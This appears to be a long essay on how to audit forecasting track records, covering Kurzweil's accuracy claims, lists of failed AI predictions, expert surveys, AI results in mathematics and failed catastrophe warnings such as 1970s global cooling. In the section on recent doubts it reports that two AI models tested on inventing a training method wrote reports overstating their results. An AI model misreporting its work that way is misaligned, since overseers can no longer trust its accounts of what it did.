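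Kurzweil claims to have been right 86% of the time. His business partner Peter Diamandis repeated that figure, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked the list as it stood when Diamandis cited it and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate had come true. Including a few doubtful cases would have made it 7 out of 62, or 11%. The 86% figure includes 12 predictions rated "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two late, but this explains little of the difference. Counting those 12 as failures would still leave 115 claimed successes out of 147, or 78%.

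### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded that the futurists' record was "fine", while Luu thought it was poor, but they looked at mostly different people. Kurzweil is the only forecaster both discuss, and Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would score significantly higher than his futurists even under stricter rules. This fits his finding that people with deep knowledge of one industry did better than the futurists, who he thought had only a "cocktail party" understanding of their subjects. He admits that he picked those more successful forecasters from memory, so they are a selected sample.

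Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what to count. Karnofsky left out ambiguous cases and near misses, but Luu argues that a near miss is a miss. The table shows that this matters less than one might expect, since the three writers were right 37% of the time even if every doubtful case is counted as wrong. Luu's more serious complaint is that some of the successes were not really predictions. Arb's scorers gave full marks to a statement that computers "may well" encourage human creativity, which no event could have refuted, and to several statements that an existing trend would become somewhat more important. Luu would not have scored the statement about creativity at all.

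The share of Kurzweil's predictions that count as true depends on how raters' votes are combined. Stuart Armstrong, who writes on the forum LessWrong, asked volunteers to rate 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, using a five-point scale from true to false. According to Luu, Karnofsky took 12% of the predictions to be true, but 12% was the share of all votes that were "true". If ten people rate the same ten predictions and each person calls a different one true, then 10% of the votes are "true", although each prediction is rejected by nine of the ten people. Luu averaged the votes for each prediction and found that only three of the 105, about 3%, came out as true.

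Luu's method measures the right thing, but it is hard on Kurzweil. An average can come close to the end of a scale only if nearly everyone agrees, so a few dissenting votes can stop a prediction from counting as true. The same rule makes it difficult for a prediction to count as false, and only 32 did. The other 70 fell in between, and Luu replies that a prediction read as written is false if it is anything less than true. Kurzweil's record is poor by either method. On Karnofsky's own account, 52% of the ratings or predictions were flatly "false", and unfavourable verdicts outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one.

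The deeper disagreement is about what a good score would be. Tetlock could compare his experts with someone who gave each of three outcomes an equal chance, but nobody knows how often a guesser would be right about life in 2014, because there is no fixed list of things that might have happened. Karnofsky acknowledges this and thinks that being right about half the time is impressive if the predictions were difficult. He finds two other studies, with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, hard to interpret for the same reason. Luu notes that Kurzweil's successes tended to be safe predictions, such as the absence of a giant economic collapse, so they do little to support his bold ones.

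Arb tried to deal with this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. Heinlein looks much worse on the difficult ones, with one right and sixteen wrong, while Asimov is still right about half the time. But the scorers already knew what had happened, and hindsight can make a successful prediction look easy. The label for the highest rating was "prescient", which people normally use only for predictions that came true. A fairer method would be to show the predictions to historians of technology along with what people knew at the time, or to compare them with rival forecasts from the same year.

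Luu's strict scoring is the better guide for deciding whether to trust a precise statement about the future. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasts are so unreliable that people should ignore them, and for that, a third of difficult predictions coming true would be enough to matter. Both audits show that many promises fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong when they say something is impossible. The futurists mostly predicted that new things would come, and Karnofsky chose not to have Arb record how confident the three writers were.

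### Compiling a usable record

Anyone who wants to know that error rate will have to compile a better record. Readers can also use the steps below to judge someone else's record, because they can tell when a step was skipped.

1. **Fix the frame.** Choose a source that someone drew up without knowing the outcomes, such as a society's membership list or every issue of a journal for one year. A search is riskier. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, looked for Elon Musk's predictions partly by searching his posts for words such as "predict" and "forecast". A search like that can easily miss a blunt dismissal, because people who say that something will never work seldom call it a forecast. If a compiler can't say where the forecasts came from, or got them by asking readers for examples, there was no frame.

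2. **Include everyone on it.** Some people will have made no forecasts and others will have refused to answer, but the record should say how many there were and why they are missing, as Luu's does. A record in which every name is famous has almost certainly skipped this step, since most members of any profession are obscure.

3. **Write the resolution rules first.** Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a set of guidelines for people who write forecasting questions, recommends Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which asks whether someone who could really see the future would be able to give a definite answer. The rules should also settle in advance what to do about a forecast that comes true two years late. Be suspicious of categories such as "essentially correct" that first appear alongside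 the results.

4. **Keep the unresolved cases.** Many of the forecasts Luu found were for 2081 or later, and undated dismissals may stay open for ever. The record should list them with the date of each forecast, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive. If the hits and misses add up to the total and some of the forecasts had no deadline, the compiler has either dropped the open cases or guessed how they will end.

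5. **Have someone else score.** Tetlock found that experts remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. In the first chapter of his book, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he describes supporters of the Iraq war who answered the failure to find weapons by saying that the weapons would still turn up, or that overestimating them had been the right mistake to make. Luu mentions a futurist who scored himself at five out of ten, while most readers on a forum gave him none. Critics can be just as biased, so it is best to use two scorers with no stake in the result and to report how often they disagree. The sign here is a score from the forecaster, a business partner or a known opponent, with nobody else checking it.

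6. **Publish the misses and the hits.** Readers need the full wording of every forecast and the verdict on it, so that they can apply a different rule if they prefer. Arb released its spreadsheets and offered five dollars for each cell that a reader got it to change. A percentage without a list behind it may hide generous scoring, and a list without a total is only a collection.

Very few people will do all this because of one quotation in an article, but a small version takes only an afternoon. The reader can find the book, speech or survey that the failed forecast came from and score every other forecast in it by rules written down beforehand. The count should exclude the famous failure, because it is the reason the reader chose that source.

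## Judging collections of failed AI forecasts

In arguments about AI, people who doubt rapid progress cite failed forecasts from researchers who promised thinking machines by dates that have long passed, while people who expect rapid progress cite failed forecasts that computers would never do things they now do, or not for a very long time.

| Promises that came late or not at all | Denials that events overtook |
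|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years (a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997) | Piet Hut, 1997: computers may need a hundred years to beat people at the board game Go (they needed nineteen) |
| Simon, 1965: within twenty years machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Yann LeCun, 2022: a model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it (models could answer such questions by 2023) |
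| Marvin Minsky, 1970: a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | Ed Zitron, 2024: language models will not get any better at avoiding false statements (they did) |
| John Storrs Hall, 2011: within a decade AIs will be replacing scientists | Mockery of models that could not reliably multiply (AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026) |

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) give Hall's forecast as an example in *How We're Predicting AI*. The mockery is harder to attribute to anyone. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls it from a few years ago, and in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz remembers people gloating. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge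 of the AI company Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal models.

Both lists can be long even if forecasters as a group are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Suppose that in 1960 a hundred people each picked a different year from 1970 to 2069 as the year a computer would first beat a top Go player. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Forty-six of the guesses would be too early and go on the list of promises, 53 would be too late and go on the list of denials, and one would be right.

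### One entry from each list

Minsky's promise appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a robot called Shakey. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. He had an obvious reason to disown the remark, but a careful compiler would instead use his 1967 book *Computation*, in which he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Minsky co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, so he easily passes the panel test. Both versions of the forecast failed, but the magazine version is easier to score because it had a deadline, 1978, while "a generation" could mean twenty years or more than thirty.

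But Minsky may not have been typical. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as there are people known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of those he surveyed correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

Hut's denial comes from an interview in the *New York Times* in July 1997, two months after a computer beat the world chess champion. He said only that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, and retellings can easily drop the "might". He is also an astrophysicist who enjoyed Go, so nobody choosing a panel on game-playing programs would have picked him. A good choice would have been Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs. In 2014 Coulom told *Wired* that a computer might need ten more years, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. It took two years, so both men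 overestimated the time needed, Coulom by eight years and Hut by about eighty.

Pessimists about Go usually reasoned that the game has far too many possible positions for a computer to search the way chess programs did. That is still true, but AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to pick out the few moves worth examining. The pessimists were right about the method they knew, as Rutherford was about firing protons at lithium. They were wrong only if they assumed that no other method would work.

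### A database of predictions

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, searched the literature for AI predictions instead of relying on famous ones. They found 257 made since 1950, and 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts.

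Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of these forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert. The expert forecasts often differed by fifty years. About a third of them (21 of 62) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. That is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that few people will remember to check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, when it might save them. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of that date, so the theory failed.

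Their best-known conclusion was that experts did no better than anyone else. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this to a spreadsheet error, and both men agree. The database didn't record whether a forecaster was an expert. It recorded how each forecast was made, and 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The comparison counted Ray Kurzweil and four others as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert.

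The mistake came to light because the data were public. Once the forecasters were sorted by what they did, the groups' forecasts differed. Of researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group put it more than 75 years away.

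The database has another limit that no correction can remove. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed by then had failed, and no forecast could yet have been too late. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would come in 1990 was wrong, but a prediction of 2050 couldn't be judged yet. Armstrong and Sotala thought it damning that the fifteen forecasts that had failed by 2012 resembled the rest, but those fifteen could only have failed by being too early.

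### Famous forecasts and public ones

In a later paper, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied five famous AI predictions and concluded, among other things, that experts are generally overconfident. One of the predictions was the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers expected significant progress in a single summer. Another was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early criticism of the field.

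A reader on an internet forum objected that this choice guaranteed the result. Dreyfus was in the sample because he had turned out to be partly right, and cautious experts of the 1960s were missing because nobody remembers them. Outsiders who are right and experts who are badly wrong both become famous. Someone replied that the Dartmouth plan was famous and very wrong, so hindsight did not seem to bias the sample in one direction. That reply fails because the reader had predicted that the sample would contain famous experts who were wrong. A better reply accepted the objection but pointed out that conference polls, whose respondents aren't selected for fame, also seem to show overconfidence.

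If so, the polls are the evidence and the five case studies only illustrate it.

The way a survey is counted also affects the failure rate. A reader of *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's online account of the database, asked why a survey of many experts should count as one prediction. The database had a single entry for Michie's survey. Suppose that eight researchers made public promises that failed, and that a survey reached eighty others, of whom twenty also named a date that was too early. If the survey counts as one entry, represented by its median, eight of the nine entries were too early (89%), compared with 28 of 88 predictions (32%) if each person is counted separately.

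Public forecasts of AI are likely to skew toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print it. Compilers add to the bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a computer can pass for human in conversation. An early version of the database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

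The bias can arise even if everyone is honest and every book gets published. In AI Impacts' example, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will describe a world without it. Someone who collects dates from these books will find only five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median prediction of all ten authors is 2050.

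AI Impacts measured the effect by comparing published statements with surveys, whose participants mostly agree to take part before seeing the questions. The statements gave earlier dates, but by less than a decade. Choice of profession seems to matter more. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes forecasts from the field too early by on the order of decades. That estimate relies partly on the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, and some of that gap could come from what AGI researchers knew.

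Correcting for bias can go too far, because a biased group can still be nearer the truth than an unbiased one that knows less. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that company leaders, who expected AGI in two to five years, are obviously selected for optimism and have money to raise, but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that forecasts about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

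Careful forecasts can also put AI progress too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and predicted its arrival around the 2050s. In a discussion on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged this far too late, mainly because Cotra had underestimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power required. A commenter suspected that social pressure had determined the answer in advance, since a much earlier date would have sounded absurd. Alexander had become less convinced of this after looking into it, because Cotra had used the only study of algorithmic progress that existed. The commenter replied that her later revision changed about five other things, so she could have reached an earlier date without changing her estimate of algorithmic progress. Neither can prove their view, but correcting AI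 forecasts only for enthusiasm may overlook forecasters' fear of looking foolish.

### An audit of one sceptic

The writer Ed Zitron says that the AI industry is a bubble and its products have stopped improving. Luu examined his forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) and found that those already settled had generally failed. For example, Zitron said in a November 2024 talk that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that big technology firms were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $69 billion to $83 billion.

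Luu picked Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. Luu had already come across a screenshot of somebody else's list of Zitron's failures, so he had reason to expect a bad record. He knew that the list might be biased and didn't rely on it. Instead, he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped the predictions he thought ChatGPT had misread. These would generally have been wrong on ChatGPT's reading, so dropping them improved Zitron's record.

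Luu also excluded predictions that nothing could refute and predictions that were almost bound to come true, which is more debatable. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. The compiler of the first list had quoted only part of this forecast and scored it as a failure. Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. He is right that a forecaster could improve any score by adding such statements. But he decided which ones were uninformative when he already knew the outcomes, and removing correct forecasts at that stage makes a record look worse. A fairer audit would report the score with and without these predictions.

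The audit meets the standards for a usable record better than a collection does, but it is well short of a complete count. Nobody can tell which predictions ChatGPT missed, and Luu himself scored the ones it found. He expected his post to contain errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant a different model. He thought a team of independent raters would do the job better but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

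The audit can show overconfidence without an error rate because Zitron expressed near-certainty so often. He wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the chief executive should have been fired for it, but Gemini went on to reach 750 million users.

It shows very little about other sceptics. Luu recommends another critic of AI as well reasoned, although he disagrees with that critic's conclusions. He also quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks that large audiences go to people whose positions leave no room for doubt. If Zalewski is right, the most cited sceptics will tend to be overconfident, and so will the most cited optimists. Kurzweil's 7% likewise shows very little about others who expect rapid progress. When people bring up the failures of AI enthusiasts, Luu answers that those failures don't make Zitron any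 less wrong. By the same reasoning, Zitron's failures don't make the enthusiasts any less wrong.

Zitron's financial and technical claims also need to be judged separately, because an AI company could go bankrupt while its models kept improving. Some of Alexander's readers thought Zitron's claims about funding were stronger than his claims about technology. Luu found that Zitron's financial predictions had also failed so far, but accepts that some valuations may still fall.

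### Forecasts recorded in advance

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It had 172 questions and 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

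| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the rate of progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 2 in 1,000. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the results were far from independent, and it would be fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four.

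The same people expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on all these questions, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI results alone therefore don't show that optimists forecast better.

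Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Someone who quotes only the Olympiad figure is selecting one result from a complete record. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* had already warned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' skill carried over to technical subjects or to the distant future. Most of the questions remain open. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

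Larger panels reduce the bias that comes from who chooses to speak. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. The combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions are so close that a difference of 69 years suggests many respondents had no settled view, a problem that even a perfectly representative sample cannot correct.

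In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) started a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions about once a month. Their answers should eventually show how well experts forecast on questions with near deadlines, and whether they improve.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes detailed scenarios, revises its own forecasts in public. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had AI taking over AI research in 2027, and by early 2026 its authors expected things to go more slowly. Then the dates moved back again:

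- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made only small changes to the dates, but added new methods because the old one had "huge weaknesses".
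- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, the boldest of them had given that an even chance of happening before 2029.

The November change came after METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

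That forecast gave a date and a probability, and it was wrong because it was too slow. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3. If the speed-up was that low, AI's share would be well below 1.7 and the forecast would have been much less wrong. The new date is also a forecast. Revisions in one direction show that events keep surprising the forecasters, but nobody can score the claim about 2027 until the year is over.

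In these records, most of the recent errors about benchmarks, mathematics and the pace of AI research were underestimates of progress, while the older promises of human-level AI were overestimates. The questions were very different, since a benchmark has a fixed test and a near deadline, while the promises of the 1960s were about all of human ability.

### Counting solved problems

Mathematics now has something close to a proper denominator, because djbinder has ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. As of early December 2026, 32 of the top hundred had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

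Ranking by mentions is a good way to choose the problems because it depends on what mathematicians cared about, not on what AI could do. It keeps problems that remain open, which a list of AI successes would leave out, and it allows a comparison with human mathematicians on the same problems. Anyone who repeats the exercise should count only mentions from before AI began solving the problems, since a famous AI proof will prompt many new papers about the problem it solved.

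djbinder used the same ranking to test a common way of playing down these results, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample can settle a general claim with a single case, so a tireless search might find one without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human ones over the past decade. The excuse is wrong.

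This count gives the share of famous problems that were solved, not the share of attempts that succeed. For the second share, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. Two months earlier, the newsletter Understanding AI had guessed that an earlier batch of ten solutions was at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried, since the company had not given the total.

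Other lists show how much depends on the rule for counting a success. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years before the site recorded it. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a stricter rule. It counts a problem on its list of 50 open problems as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It refused to count one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. As of August 2026, three of the 50 had been solved. *About FrontierMath* calls AI's earlier successes an "existence proof" and explains that Epoch AI built the list to answer questions that such a proof leaves open.

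These results surprised people who knew the subject well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Counting this as a failed forecast would be misleading, because Santens was recalling in October what he used to think, and nobody had recorded it as a forecast. The website had also asked for gut reactions, which people are more likely to send if they are astonished. His remark is good evidence that the result was hard, but weak evidence of how many mathematicians had ruled it out.

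In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why some things are so hard to forecast. They argued that projects that need only a lot of work are fairly predictable, while nobody can say when a new idea will come. They took the age of the hypothesis as a hint that a proof was not close. A proof came fourteen years later, and their advice to use very wide margins of error was a better guide than the hypothesis's age.

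### Doubts that have held so far

Some recent doubts about AI have held up in tests so far. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, for which it asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

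In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss important findings. But two of them matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

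These tests are much better evidence than a collection of embarrassing chatbot answers, because Epoch chose the tasks before it knew how the models would do and published the partial successes along with the failures. However, the tests are small, and the graders judged the work against their own house style of research. The results also do not contradict METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research. A company can work much faster with AI that cannot invent a training method or run a project alone, because people still choose the questions and check the results.

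These doubts were only weeks old in early December 2026, and they are correct descriptions of particular models.

### What a present denial rests on

Anyone who hears that AI cannot do something should ask why not. The categories that distinguish dismissals of perpetual motion from dismissals of early flight also apply to AI, but some reasons for dismissal are specific to AI.

A mathematical theorem is the strongest reason to predict that machines can't do a task, provided that the theorem covers the task. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines could never equal human minds. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system able to do arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove, and Lucas thought a person could see that the statement was true. Armstrong and Sotala found that Lucas had tacitly assumed a computer program is a flawless logical system, when a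 real program may be as limited and inconsistent as a person. They found a similar gap in an argument from the theorem that no method of solving problems is better than average in every conceivable situation. That theorem doesn't rule out a program that outdoes people in every situation people ever meet. Gödel's theorem remains true, and so does the proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But attempts to extend such results to ordinary tasks, which people manage without solving undecidable problems, have failed.

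LeCun based his forecast on the belief that no text explained that things on a table move with it. But people do write about spilled coffee and luggage on train racks, and models evidently inferred the rest. Claims that text lacks the necessary information are worth testing directly, by asking models many versions of the question. These claims are strongest when the facts were never written down in any form, such as what happened at a private meeting, because a model has nothing to infer them from.

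Many denials rest only on the fact that current models fail, and they deserve belief for as long as those models are current. Early in 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that a gold medal at the Olympiad was a pretty good baseline for what to expect of AI, while noting that AI had helped to resolve a few open problems. That was sensible at the time, but by the end of July people had used AI to refute a 153-year-old conjecture, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. A manager deciding whether to give a research project to AI next week should take Epoch's tests seriously, but someone choosing a career for the next ten years should give them much less weight and look at how fast the scores have been changing.

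Another common reason is that progress is about to stop. One of Alexander's readers argued that such predictions have a much worse record than predictions that a trend will continue. This is partly arithmetic. If a trend lasts ten years, someone who predicts its end every year will be wrong nine times and right once, while someone who always predicts another year will have the opposite record, even though neither knows when it will end. The tournament result is better evidence, because extending the trend beat individual forecasters across a fixed set of questions. To outweigh it, someone who expects a halt needs to say what will run out, by when, and why nobody will find a substitute. Zitron argued in 2024 that models could not reduce their errors any further, but Luu had already noticed that a program could run AI-written code, check whether it passed its tests and try again.

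AI developers might run out of money before they run out of ideas. Alexander thought that a collapse in investment would delay AI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed firms' data centres cheaply and continue the work. One reader replied that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the supply of computing power would stop accelerating. Both arguments are about when AI will be able to do something, so expecting a crash is no reason to say that AI will never be able to do it.

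Some denials about AI don't concern any ability. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program which follows rules for manipulating symbols does not thereby understand them, however well it behaves. His argument gives no reason to expect bad exam results, and no exam result or proof can refute it. A claim that AI doesn't "really" reason can be tested if it implies that AI will fail at a specific task, but otherwise it belongs in neither list.

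## Judging collections of catastrophes that never came

People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated have their own collections of failed warnings. These include warnings of mass famine in the 1970s, a new ice age and nuclear winter, as well as moral panics over new machines and new habits such as drinking coffee. The catastrophes never came, and the people who cite them expect that those predicted for AI won't either.

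### A pattern that does not depend on truth

The best argument of this kind explains why false warnings spread. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor describes how predictions of technological doom have caught on since the First World War. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound on its own assumptions. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, using looser arguments but keeping their caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these descriptions without the caveats. The public loses interest after waiting twenty or thirty years, even if nobody has refuted the original argument.

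Landau-Taylor gives many examples. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attack from the air. In 1950 Leo Szilard, who had been right about the chain reaction, popularised the idea of a "cobalt bomb" that would spread long-lasting radiation. Many people came to fear that such bombs would kill everyone on Earth, though Landau-Taylor says the weather spreads fallout too unevenly for that. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added predictions of exhausted resources and poisonous pollution.

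If there is always an audience for frightening stories, one about AI could become popular whether or not AI is dangerous. Its popularity would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, making it little evidence either way about whether the warning is true. Landau-Taylor accepts this. He says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he agrees that technology's power to destroy grows over time. Citing his list as proof that AI is safe goes beyond what he claims.

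Ryan Briggs has also argued that warnings about AI closely resemble religious prophecies of a messiah. The essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* was written in reply, and in a comment under it Briggs relays a response to his argument that he thinks people have underrated. If AI is a real but strange danger, people who struggle to explain it will fall back on stories they already know, so the resemblance would appear even if the warnings were true.

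The verdict on an old warning also depends on which part the compiler scores. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. But bombers did devastate London, Dresden and Tokyo. A compiler can fairly list Baldwin's speech as a failure, even though a city council that built air-raid shelters after hearing it would have made a good decision.

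### Global cooling

Researchers have compared the famous examples of global cooling forecasts with a nearly complete count. The usual story is that climate scientists in the 1970s agreed the world was about to get colder, so nobody should trust them now about warming. People who tell this story mostly cite magazines. *Time* wrote in 1974 that odd weather might be "the harbinger of another ice age", and *Newsweek* published "The Cooling World" a year later.

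*The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) re-examines these articles. *Newsweek* quoted four scientists by name, none of whom made a forecast. *Time* named only one scientist who made a forecast, and he thought the cooling might be temporary. In 1973 *Science Digest* told its readers to prepare for an ice age "soon", which it defined as in 200 to 2,000 years. In 1975 the *New York Times* ran one headline saying that major cooling might lie ahead and another reporting a warming trend.

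The cooling that reporters described was real. Average temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, mainly because the Northern Hemisphere was cooling, and the severe winters of 1972 and 1973 made the trend news.

To find out what scientists were publishing, Peterson and his co-authors searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979. They used terms such as "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling", and followed up references in the papers they found. They kept papers that dealt with the climate over the coming decades or century, and sorted them by the direction of temperature change they supported.

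| Direction | Papers | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Warming papers outnumbered cooling papers six to one and received 73% of the citations. A 1971 paper by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider accounts for 144 of the 325 citations of cooling papers. They calculated that four times as much dust and haze in the air might be enough to start an ice age. Critics soon found mistakes in the paper, and by 1975 Schneider was publishing warming papers.

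A weakness of the count is that many of the papers made no forecast. They calculated how carbon dioxide or haze would affect temperatures, and Peterson and colleagues classified them by that result because scientists generally accepted that both were increasing. The table therefore shows what the research implied, which may differ from what each scientist expected. A 1977 survey provides some evidence of those expectations. The 24 leading climatologists surveyed leaned towards slight warming.

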